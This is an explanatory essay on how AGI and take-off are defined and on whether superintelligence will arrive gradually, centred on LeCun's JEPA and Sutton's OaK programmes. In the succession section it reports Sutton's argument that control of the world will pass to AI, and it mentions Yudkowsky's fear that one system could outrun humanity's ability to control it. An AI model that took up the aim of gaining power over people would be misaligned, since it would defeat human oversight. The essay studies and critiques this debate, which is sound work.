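# Will superhuman AI arrive gradually? AGI hype, take-off and the argument from understanding the mind

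## What AGI, take-off and gradual progress mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program or a speech recognizer, which can do only one. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Several large companies are trying to build AGI and then superintelligence. Researchers disagree about whether this would happen in a sudden leap, smoothly but very fast, or over decades as scientists solve one problem after another. Some doubt that the term "AGI" refers to anything that could arrive on a particular day.

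Much of this disagreement is substantive, but some of it arises because people use the same words differently. People define AGI in competing ways. The online catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen meanings for "take-off", and "gradual" can stand for at least four different claims.

### What would count as AGI

The term AGI is older than the companies that now use it. The science journalist Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a small group of researchers adopted it in the 1990s, when talk of thinking machines could make a scientist look like a crank. One of them, Ben Goertzel, expected machines to reach the human level and then surpass it, because "the human level is an arbitrary point".

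OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets an economic standard, which a system can meet regardless of how it does the work or whether it can learn a job that is new to it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI in psychological terms, as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5,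 from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

A system that does most paid work better than people do, and copes with its lack of memory by keeping files of notes, is AGI by OpenAI's charter. If the notes do not pass the memory tests, it can score at most 90% with Hendrycks and colleagues, because memory is one of ten equally weighted parts and the others cannot make up for a zero. They test each ability directly so that workarounds cannot conceal gaps. Conversely, a system that scored 100% would have the mental abilities of an educated adult with no particular trade, since Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialized know-how and physical skill and describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Such a system could be AGI by their definition and still fail the charter's test.

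"Human-level AI" is usually a synonym for AGI, but the term doesn't specify which human. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks as the standard. Expert surveys are often about something far more demanding, namely unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

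Genewein and colleagues call a system superintelligent only if it reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Superhuman skill in one field, like that of the Go program AlphaGo, does not qualify. Level of skill is separate from generality; as Musser points out, a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

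Reactions to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 showed these differences. Greg Brockman, the company's president, thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The researchers in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) were unconvinced. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, expected testers to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, objected that OpenAI's charter uses what labor markets reward as the threshold for intelligence, and that the company's other definition, AI "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans, or smarter at what. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles Astra had done very well on, saw meaningful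 progress toward generalization but declined to call the model AGI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI had already arrived with the first large language models, which were clumsy but could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, doesn't call today's systems AGI because they need so much more text than a person does to learn.

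Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried to map such disagreements systematically by testing definitions of AGI against the claim that current systems qualify because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on stages of capability, psychological tests or efficiency in learning new skills did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without data on how far AI had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, so the scores deserve little weight, but the definitions clearly disagree even without them. Some critics go further and argue that the concept of AGI is incoherent because human intelligence isn't general either (*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*,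 2026).

### How developers make current systems

The zero for long-term memory has to do with the way developers build these models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, in effect a huge array of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict text. In the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly guesses the next word in a passage, and the training program adjusts the numbers after each guess to make the right word a little more likely. Predicting well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model learns by trial and error from a reward signal. For example, the model attempts a programming task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The developer then typically freezes the numbers and releases the model. After that, the model retains what it picks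 up in use only as text, in the conversation or in saved notes. Continual learning, which goes on during use and does not erase what the system learned before, would remove that limit.

The other ingredient is computing power. According to estimates collected by Genewein and colleagues, the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Each year, better algorithms have also cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third of what it was the year before. Multiplying these factors gives 11.25-fold yearly growth in "effective compute", which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. The effect on ability is less certain. If every further step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute, ability rises in a straight line. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it also rises tenfold a year. Genewein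 and colleagues consider both possible, and anything in between.

### Timelines and take-off

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its important features are speed and smoothness. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence forty years later has a short timeline and a slow take-off. A long timeline can also go with a fast take-off, for example if AGI arrives in 2070 or later and superintelligence follows within a month.

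Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a two-by-two matrix of short or long timelines and slow or fast take-off, and wrote that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow take-off the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by two outsiders, reconstructs the reasoning, which depends on the idea that a later start could mean a faster take-off. If computing hardware accumulates for years before anyone finds the method that makes full use of it (a "compute overhang"), that method will have a vast stock of machines to run on from the first day. One reader objected that the speed of take-off depends mostly on the technology and is not something a company can choose.

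Both terms depend on what counts as "AGI", which is disputed. If Agüera y Arcas is right about the early language models, the take-off has been under way for years, but judging by the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, it had not begun in 2025.

### Four claims that "gradual" can make

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* favors a gradual transition over a sudden one because people and institutions need time to adapt. It also expects powerful AI to greatly speed up progress in the world, and says that even a transition that starts slowly would probably be fast in its final stages. Whether such a transition counts as gradual depends on what "gradual" means.

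Gradual progress may mean continuous progress, in which capability doesn't jump. The researcher Katja Grace calls such a jump a discontinuity, and defines it as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what one would expect from past progress. She measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate.

A hypothetical measure of capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in one year, 64-fold in two and 512-fold in three. This growth is fast but contains no jump, because every month brings the same 19% gain. If the score then rose sixteenfold overnight with the release of one new model, that discontinuity would equal four doublings, or sixteen months of earlier progress. The same jump would equal sixteen years of progress if the measure had been doubling only every four years, so a jump of a given size represents less time when the earlier trend is faster.

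A curve can grow faster than exponentially and still have no break. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings takes less than eight months in total, so the measure passes every finite level within eight months. This is hyperbolic growth, and Genewein and colleagues note that in real systems frictions usually set in long before the curve gets near its limit. Someone who had extrapolated a steady four-month doubling would call this growth a discontinuity, but someone who had noticed the doubling times shrinking would not. Grace leaves the choice of extrapolation to judgment.

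"Gradual" may also mean slow in calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a take-off slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, so even a "slow" take-off in Christiano's sense would bring upheaval. Raemon complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that people had come to say "slow" when they meant "smooth", and that a smooth take-off might well be quicker than an abrupt one, since AI would be speeding up AI development all along instead of only near the end.

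A third meaning of gradual progress is that no single developer gets far ahead. This was the core of a long debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that one system could rapidly outstrip the world's ability to control it, and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected capability to grow fairly evenly across many projects. Hanson still thought change could be fast, and argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months. Smooth progress can also leave rivals far apart. Rifles improved in small steps over many decades, but the nations that could afford to make them gained an enormous advantage over those that could not.

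Finally, the word may describe diffusion, the spread of a technology through products, firms and habits after its invention. Most employers may not change anything until years after a laboratory has the technology. The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed measuring take-off by how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity grows.

Each of these four claims can hold while the other three fail, as some invented cases show.

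| The one claim that holds | A case in which the other three fail |
|---|---|
| Capability shows no jump | One company's models double in capability every four months for three years, while its rivals' models double once a year. Firms everywhere put each release to work within days. |
| The change is slow in calendar time | Superintelligence takes fifty years to follow AGI. Progress stands still for a decade at a time between great leaps. The same laboratory makes every leap, and each one remakes the economy within months. |
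| No developer gets far ahead | A new algorithm appears in an open publication and gives every laboratory the same enormous leap in one week. Superintelligence follows within a month and is in general use by the end of the year. |
| Effects on society spread slowly | One laboratory leaps to superintelligence in a week. Licensing rules, old equipment and mistrust keep it out of most workplaces for thirty years. |

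Some of these are far-fetched, especially the last. In practice the claims may well be connected, as Raemon's argument suggests, but anyone who infers one from another needs to give a reason.

### "AGI hype" and the four positions

Critics use "AGI hype" to mean confident predictions that AGI will arrive soon, made by people who define it loosely and stand to profit from it. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who said AGI was coming "very, very soon" at the announcement of Stargate, a project to build AI infrastructure. Hanna and Bender think most definitions of AGI suit the financial interests of whoever offers them. More recently, OpenAI executives said the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal system by the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a report in the Chinese trade publication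 TMTPost. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about the warnings, and calls claims of an imminent AGI catastrophe spurious.

OpenAI has a commercial stake in AGI, which was once a trigger in its contract with Microsoft even though the term had no agreed definition. Brockman now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as confirmation that it had become a marketing term, and Altman himself has called it an "irrelevant marketing term". None of this settles when capable systems will arrive. Confident dates for AGI have been wrong before, but OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make its predictions false.

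Four positions divide the debate. Some leading AI researchers expect superhuman intelligence to come step by step, as science works out how minds learn, model the world and plan. Others regard AI as what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology". They deny that AGI is a milestone and expect AI's effects to spread at a pace societies can absorb. Yudkowsky and others expect AI to jump suddenly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, before the rest of the world can respond. Christiano and others expect continuous progress, but think it will be fast enough to transform the world within years.

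## The case that superhuman intelligence will come step by step, as the mind is understood

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton are probably the best-known researchers who expect superhuman intelligence to come from a better understanding of how minds work. Both have won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, LeCun for work on deep neural networks and Sutton for reinforcement learning. Both dislike the term AGI, think LLMs lack something essential, and have recently founded companies to build it. But only LeCun has argued at length that superhuman intelligence can't arrive suddenly. Sutton also treats AI as a long scientific project, so his view is easily mistaken for LeCun's, but his view of the pace is rather different.

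### LeCun's argument that superintelligence is "not going to be an event"

LeCun gave the fullest version of his argument in 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, in a conversation published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He didn't number his premises, but they can be laid out like this:

1. Intelligent behavior requires an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning, and planning at several levels of detail. LLMs have none of these, or have them only "in a very primitive way".
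2. Researchers still have to develop some of the basic techniques for each ability, and then get all of them to work together in one system. This will take years.
3. The first systems to have all the abilities will have them at about the level of a cat or a parrot. Researchers will work up from there.
4. Many groups will do this work, and a breakthrough in one laboratory will quickly reach the others.
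5. So nobody will discover the secret of intelligence, turn on a machine and find that it is superintelligent. Progress will be gradual.

He expected the work to take "at least a decade and probably much more", partly because researchers had yet to run into many of the problems and couldn't know whether they would be easy to solve. As an example of how breakthroughs spread, he pointed out that others reproduced the Go program AlphaGo within three months, without detailed information about it. Engineers take what they know to new employers, and just knowing that something is possible makes it worth a rival's time to try.

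The ability LeCun stresses most is physical understanding, because he thinks text contains too little information to teach it. An LLM of the time was trained on about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take someone 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes, some fifty times as much as the LLM. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may teach more than a byte of vision. LeCun agreed that it is compressed but thought this made text harder to learn from, since learning by prediction works by finding redundancy. The byte count is still a crude measure, because most of what reaches a child's eyes is detail the child never needs. LeCun's own method, described below, depends on discarding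 such detail.

LeCun, by then chairman of his own company, AMI Labs, repeated his conclusion in Seoul on October 12, 2026. He disagreed with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had been calling for slower development. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he argued that AI evolves gradually across several fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

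That exception is large, because mathematics and programming consist mostly of reasoning, and in 2024 LeCun had said that LLMs "can't really reason". It also complicates the claim about fields. If abilities mature at different times in different fields, they won't all arrive on the same day, which supports LeCun. But one field can then advance far ahead of the rest, and software is the field that matters most to people who expect AI to speed up its own development.

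### JEPA: predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun is trying to supply the missing abilities, beginning with a world model. An obvious way to train one is to show a neural network part of a video and have it predict the rest, much as an LLM predicts the next word. LeCun and colleagues at Meta tried this for about ten years, and he calls the result "a complete failure". An LLM can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary, but nobody knew a useful way to do this for every possible video frame. When a camera pans across a room, a network may predict that a wall is coming, but it can't predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet, and training on pixels penalizes it for getting these details wrong.

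LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has two main parts. An encoder, E, turns an image or video into a list of numbers, its representation. A predictor, P, works on representations only. During training, the system takes a complete input x and a damaged version x′, for example the same picture with a large block missing. It encodes both, and the predictor tries to get from the representation of the damaged version to that of the complete one. In its simplest form, training reduces the loss

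L = ‖P(E(x′)) − E(x)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. The system never has to redraw the missing pixels, so the encoder is free to leave out whatever nobody could predict. LeCun's example is a car driving past trees on a windy day. The representation should record that leaves are moving, but the position of each leaf is noise and the encoder can drop it.

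This freedom creates a problem that reconstruction doesn't have, because the network now produces its own target instead of predicting fixed pixels. If the encoder gives the same list of numbers for every input, whether a cat, a street or a blank wall, the predictor can always return that list too. The loss is then zero even though the system has learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse.

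One remedy, which LeCun used in a 1993 paper, is contrastive learning. Training also uses pairs of images known to differ, and pushes their representations apart. LeCun thinks this approach has limits and prefers methods that need no such pairs. In one family of methods, training adjusts only the copy of the encoder that receives the damaged input, and the changes are then carried over to the other copy. With some further tricks, this keeps the system from producing the same output for every input.

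V-JEPA, the video version, hides the same region of the picture across about 16 frames and predicts the representation of the full clip. LeCun said in 2024 that a classifier using these representations could identify the action in a video with good accuracy. Early results also suggested that the system could detect impossible events, such as an object vanishing or jumping from one place to another. Meta released a successor, V-JEPA 2, in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms in laboratories it had no data from.

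For planning, the predictor also needs an action as input. Given the present state s and a possible action a, such as turning the steering wheel ten degrees, it predicts the next state, s′ = P(s, a). The system can then try out sequences of actions in its model and search for the one whose predicted final state is closest to the goal. Engineers call this model predictive control and have planned rocket trajectories that way since the early 1960s. They wrote down the rocket's equations of motion, whereas a JEPA has to learn its model from observation.

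Longer plans need several levels. LeCun gives the example of travelling from an office in New York to Paris. You first plan to reach the airport and catch a plane. Reaching the airport means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street, and so on down to the muscle movements that lift you out of your chair. You couldn't plan the whole trip as muscle movements, even with unlimited computing power, because you don't know how long the taxi will take. LeCun accepted that an LLM could write out the upper levels of such a plan if it had seen similar ones, but in 2024 he thought nobody knew how to train a system to discover the right levels for itself.

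### Sutton and the science of mind

Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, has long regarded the study of artificial and natural intelligence as a single subject. In 2018 he called it "the science of mind, whether artificial or natural", and he stood by the remark when a reporter showed it to him seven years later (*The Power of Positive Reinforcement*, Edify, 2025). He again called for a unified science of mind at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, according to 金's *强化学习之父* (2026). He praised the usefulness of current AI but attributed most of that usefulness to computing power, and asked whether the science of intelligence was really advancing fast.

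Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts, whereas an LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation. Sutton thinks this leaves the LLM without a goal or a way to find out that it was wrong, though he still considers LLMs a scientific breakthrough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he estimated that fluent use of language makes up 20% or a quarter of intelligence and complained that people mistake it for the whole.

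The rest, he thinks, is something people share with other animals. In *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI researchers should study what sets humans apart, since no other animal has gone to the moon. Sutton thought the opposite was obvious. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, with language "just a small veneer on the surface".

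Patel answered with an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no individual could reason them all out. Each generation has to copy its elders, perhaps improving a detail. On this account, humans can do so much more than squirrels because they imitate, which is also how LLMs start out. Sutton accepted the account of seal hunting but called imitation a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning.

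Patel and Sutton are partly talking about different things. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, so moon rockets must owe a great deal to accumulated knowledge, as Patel says. Sutton is interested in the machinery that acquires knowledge, most of which may well be older than humans. But a squirrel raised among people doesn't learn to hunt seals or do algebra. Something in the human machinery makes culture possible, and neither Sutton nor Patel could say how much of it there is or how hard it would be to build.

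Patel's other main objection was that even if future systems learn mostly from experience, they could still start as LLMs. A model trained on human text gets some answers right from the beginning, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes, as it already had with Math Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world will respond. He saw no reason in principle against starting from human knowledge, but he objected because of the field's history. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", he had argued that researchers who started that way became attached to it and lost to those who relied on learning and computation. That history is a reason to doubt the combination, but it doesn't show that it must fail.

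### Sutton's argument for succession, and what he says about pace

Sutton also told Patel that control of the world will inevitably pass to AI, or to people whose intelligence AI has augmented. He gave the argument in four parts:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
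3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four claims and the conclusion. He objected to Sutton's calm about succession, because it could turn out well or terribly, and AI systems might gain great power quickly, before people fully understood them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much say in how the world is run, and that he thinks the world is in a bad enough state that he is open to change. He also expects people to understand AI better than they understand their children, because they design it.

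The first claim is probably the weakest, because governments that disagree about how to run the world might still agree to forbid one thing. The conclusion also doesn't depend on understanding, which Sutton puts at the center of the argument. If a company built a superintelligence by trial and error, without knowing how it worked, it could still gain resources and power.

None of the four claims includes a date or a speed. Sutton has given dates elsewhere, and they aren't especially late:

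| Occasion | What Sutton said about human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Undated slides, apparently from before 2016 | 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040, 10% never |
| Talk on the Alberta Plan, his research program, 2022 | About one chance in four by 2030 |
| On winning the Turing Award | One chance in four by 2030, even odds by 2040 |
| Conference talk, July 2026 | Perhaps 5, 10 or even 20 years away |

The slides are from Sutton's *Creating Human-level AI*; the later figures are in Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* and 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. In another interview that July, with 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton cited 2040 as the industry's median estimate and said the true date could be ten years earlier or twenty years later. His own odds for 2030 stayed the same for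 about a decade while the time left shrank, so he was raising the chance he gave to each remaining year.

We can infer little about take-off from these timelines. In his slides, Sutton describes intelligence as a matter of degree, which suits a gradual view, but he also writes that design can "make great strides" and try things much faster than biology. When Patel asked about progress beyond AGI, citing the improvement from AlphaGo to its stronger successor AlphaZero, Sutton didn't say how fast it would be. He said that with AGI "we're done", and doubted that AGIs that weren't already superhuman could teach a system anything superhuman. He thinks the science is incomplete and that today's leading method won't complete it, but it doesn't follow that he expects the rest to take long or come smoothly.

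### OaK: an agent that builds its own abstractions

Sutton proposes to complete the science with an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". It starts from a standard reinforcement learning agent with four parts. Perception identifies the agent's situation, the policy selects actions, the value function estimates how well things are going, and the transition model predicts the consequences of actions.

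The value function makes it possible to learn from distant rewards. A chess player who captures a piece hasn't won yet, but has a better chance of winning, and that improvement can reinforce the capture at once. Sutton's method for this, temporal-difference learning, computes an error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the estimated value of the old situation, V(s′) that of the new one, r any reward received on the way, and γ a number, usually just below one, that discounts the future. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected. The agent then adjusts its weights (the numbers in its neural network) to correct the estimate, and it becomes more likely to repeat the move.

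Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists three features that distinguish OaK from a standard agent of this kind. The first is that every part learns continually. Unlike a released LLM, an OaK agent would keep changing its perception, policy, values and model for as long as it ran. With conventional methods, continual learning tends to fail in two ways. New learning can overwrite old knowledge (catastrophic forgetting), or the network can gradually lose its ability to learn anything new.

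The second feature, a separate step size for every weight, is meant to prevent the forgetting. A step size determines how far a weight moves in response to an error. Suppose one weight helps to store the grammar of English and another the preferences of a new client. With a shared step size of 0.1, an unexpected email from the client changes both weights. If the grammar weight has a step size of 0.0001 and the client weight 0.5, the agent learns about the client without losing its English. No programmer could set these numbers by hand for billions of weights, so the agent has to learn them too, by using each new experience to check whether its earlier adjustments improved its predictions.

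Sutton and colleagues published an algorithm called continual backprop in *Nature* to counter the loss of learning ability. A conventional network gets random weights only once, at the start, and training gradually reduces that variety. Continual backprop keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which are useful.

The third feature is how the agent builds abstractions, in five steps:

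1. It constructs a feature, something it can notice about its situation.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask. An option is a way of behaving plus a condition for stopping.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the agent will end up if it follows the option to the end.
5. It plans with that model.

In a May 2026 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby playing (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). The baby notices that a toy made a sound and tries to repeat it. In OaK's terms, the sound is a feature and repeating it is a subtask. Shaking the toy until it sounds would be an option, and once the baby knows what shaking leads to, it can use shaking in a longer plan, perhaps to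 get a parent's attention. Options can also span much more time. A person considering a flight to another city can treat the flight as a single step, without imagining each movement along the way.

OaK addresses the same gap in planning that LeCun found, since neither Sutton nor LeCun wants programmers to choose the levels of abstraction. Sutton said in the interview with Sequoia Capital that no AI system had learned a model and then planned with it. As stated, this is too strong, because Google DeepMind's MuZero learned models of board games and video games and planned with them. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions.

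### What AMI Labs and Oak Lab have to show

LeCun's AMI Labs had raised over a billion dollars by May 2026. The best evidence for its approach comes from the JEPA models built at Meta, which learn useful representations of video and can plan short movements. In Seoul in October, LeCun was still talking about the need for a system that understands its surroundings and predicts what to do next. He said robots should be able to perform actions that nobody had trained them for.

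Oak Lab is at an earlier stage. Sutton and Javed founded it in July 2026, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies, and were still raising money that month. Sutton had told his audience in May that he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK because reliable continual learning didn't exist yet. He and Javed hope to have much better continual learning within "the next couple years". Their long-term target is a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years, given the right algorithms.

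Javed also expects early versions to be worse than the best existing models before they improve. The new algorithms have to learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so Oak Lab must train a network from scratch rather than attach them to a finished LLM. Javed thinks large companies can't go through a period of weaker results because they depend on their products. This may be right, but if early results are expected to be poor, they can't count against the approach, so outsiders will find it hard to tell for some time whether it is working.

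So far, neither company's results show that its founder has identified the right missing parts. The results are consistent with LeCun's claim that the parts take years to develop, but they would look much the same if LLM developers reached the same goal first by another method.

### The complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a more general reason to expect slow progress. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that accelerating technology would bring a "singularity", a transformation driven by superhuman machine intelligence, around 2045. Allen and Greaves accepted that computers would keep getting faster, but thought that software as capable as a human mind would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. They argued that this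 understanding gets harder to extend as it deepens, because the more closely scientists examine a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more specialized their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake". They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied the same year in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suggested, because its design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome contains about 50 million bytes of design information after compression, and that perhaps half of that concerns the brain, less information than many software packages contain. In his view, the brain's trillions of connections come from repeating a limited number of patterns and then learning from experience, and AI systems can learn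 too. He also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", researchers' tendency to be so absorbed in the next problem that they can't imagine what ten more rounds of progress will bring.

The genome argument limits how long a description of the newborn brain's design has to be. But a short description can be very hard to find, and reading the genome doesn't show how the brain works, just as reading a program's bytes doesn't show what the program is for. So Kurzweil showed that the problem is finite, but not how long it would take to solve. Allen and Greaves assumed that engineers must understand cognition before they can reproduce it. If training can produce the same abilities without that understanding, the brake slows neuroscience but not AI.

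Sutton sides with Kurzweil on complexity and goes further. He told the audience at MIT that the core of an intelligent agent might take five pages of code. That is about 15,000 bytes, less than a thousandth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. If he is right, the complexity brake hardly applies. But a sudden discovery also becomes more plausible, because a research group is more likely to stumble on five pages of code than on a vast collection of special-purpose mechanisms. Some people expect a sudden break for this reason.

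### Why missing parts don't rule out a jump

If current systems lack an ability that superintelligence requires, superintelligence isn't here yet, and it may not come soon if that ability is hard to build. LeCun's stronger conclusion, that capability won't jump, also depends on how the parts combine.

Suppose that general competence needs five abilities, each scored from 0 to 1. If competence is the average of the scores, a system with four perfect abilities and no fifth scores 0.8, and adding the fifth raises it to 1. If competence is the product of the scores, the same system scores 0 until it gains the fifth ability. Real abilities probably combine in a way somewhere between the two. Memory adds at most ten points to Hendrycks and colleagues' average, but an assistant that could learn a job over several months might be worth far more to an employer than a ten-point gain would suggest.

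Such a jump would not happen if cat-level systems came first, as LeCun predicts. If all five abilities first appear at 0.3, their product is only about 0.002. When each doubles to 0.6, the product rises 32-fold, to about 0.08. That rise is steep, but people can watch it happen and respond along the way. LeCun's argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that a complete but weak system comes first.

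There is good reason to doubt that AI will stay at the level of a cat for long. LeCun cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and calculus are easy for computers, while things any child or animal can do are hard. AI is developing in a different order from evolution, which produced cats long before mathematicians. Developers already have systems with a huge knowledge of language and, as LeCun now grants, real ability in mathematics and software. When someone builds a machine that understands the physical world as well as a cat does, others will try to connect it to those systems. LeCun expects this too, and said combining the two "is going to be a winner".

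Sutton's remark about squirrels further weakens LeCun's case for gradual progress. If a squirrel is almost all the way to a human, an animal-level machine would already be close to human level. Every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but Sutton points out that a digital mind could learn once and then be copied. Slow progress from animal to human ability is more plausible if Patel is right that humans differ substantially from other animals, though LLMs may already have acquired much of that difference from human text.

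Go is a small example of how supplying a missing part can upset a steady trend. Sutton's slides show Go programs improving steadily after 2005, when they adopted a new kind of search, with the trend extrapolated to a computer world champion in 2025. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its developers had combined this kind of search with deep neural networks, both of which already existed. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was in a sense "merely a scaling up" of a 1990s backgammon program, with an additional innovation in the search. Someone following the ideas might have seen continuity, even though the win came nine years ahead of the trend in playing strength.

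AlphaGo also shows why the quick spread of breakthroughs doesn't support LeCun's view that superhuman AI will arrive gradually. Rivals reproduced it within months, which is evidence against one developer staying far ahead. But copying an advance doesn't make it smaller, and if anything, quick copying means that a jump in one laboratory soon becomes a jump everywhere.

LeCun's best answer is that a complete mind has more parts than a Go program and gets much less clear feedback. Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, so DeepMind could test each combination of methods millions of times. A household robot has to connect vision, memory and planning in kitchens its builders never saw, and it can't practice there millions of times without breaking things. LeCun compares the work to developing jet engines, which took decades of refinement to become reliable even though engineers knew the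 principle. Javed expects new methods to start below the existing standard, which would give others time to notice an approach catching up. Both are reasons to think a jump is less likely in robots than in board games. They apply less to mathematics and software, where a computer can check the result and an AI system can practice without breaking anything.

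## The case that AGI is not a milestone and that its effects spread slowly

LeCun bases his case for gradual change on abilities that AI still lacks, so the case weakens each time AI gains one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar conclusion without relying on missing abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society, even if its abilities kept improving quickly. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

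Interest in the essay surged in 2025 when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this reaction misunderstood the essay's thesis, which concerns what happens after a capability exists. In their view, neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day should change how sympathetic anyone is to it.

### No test would show that AGI had arrived

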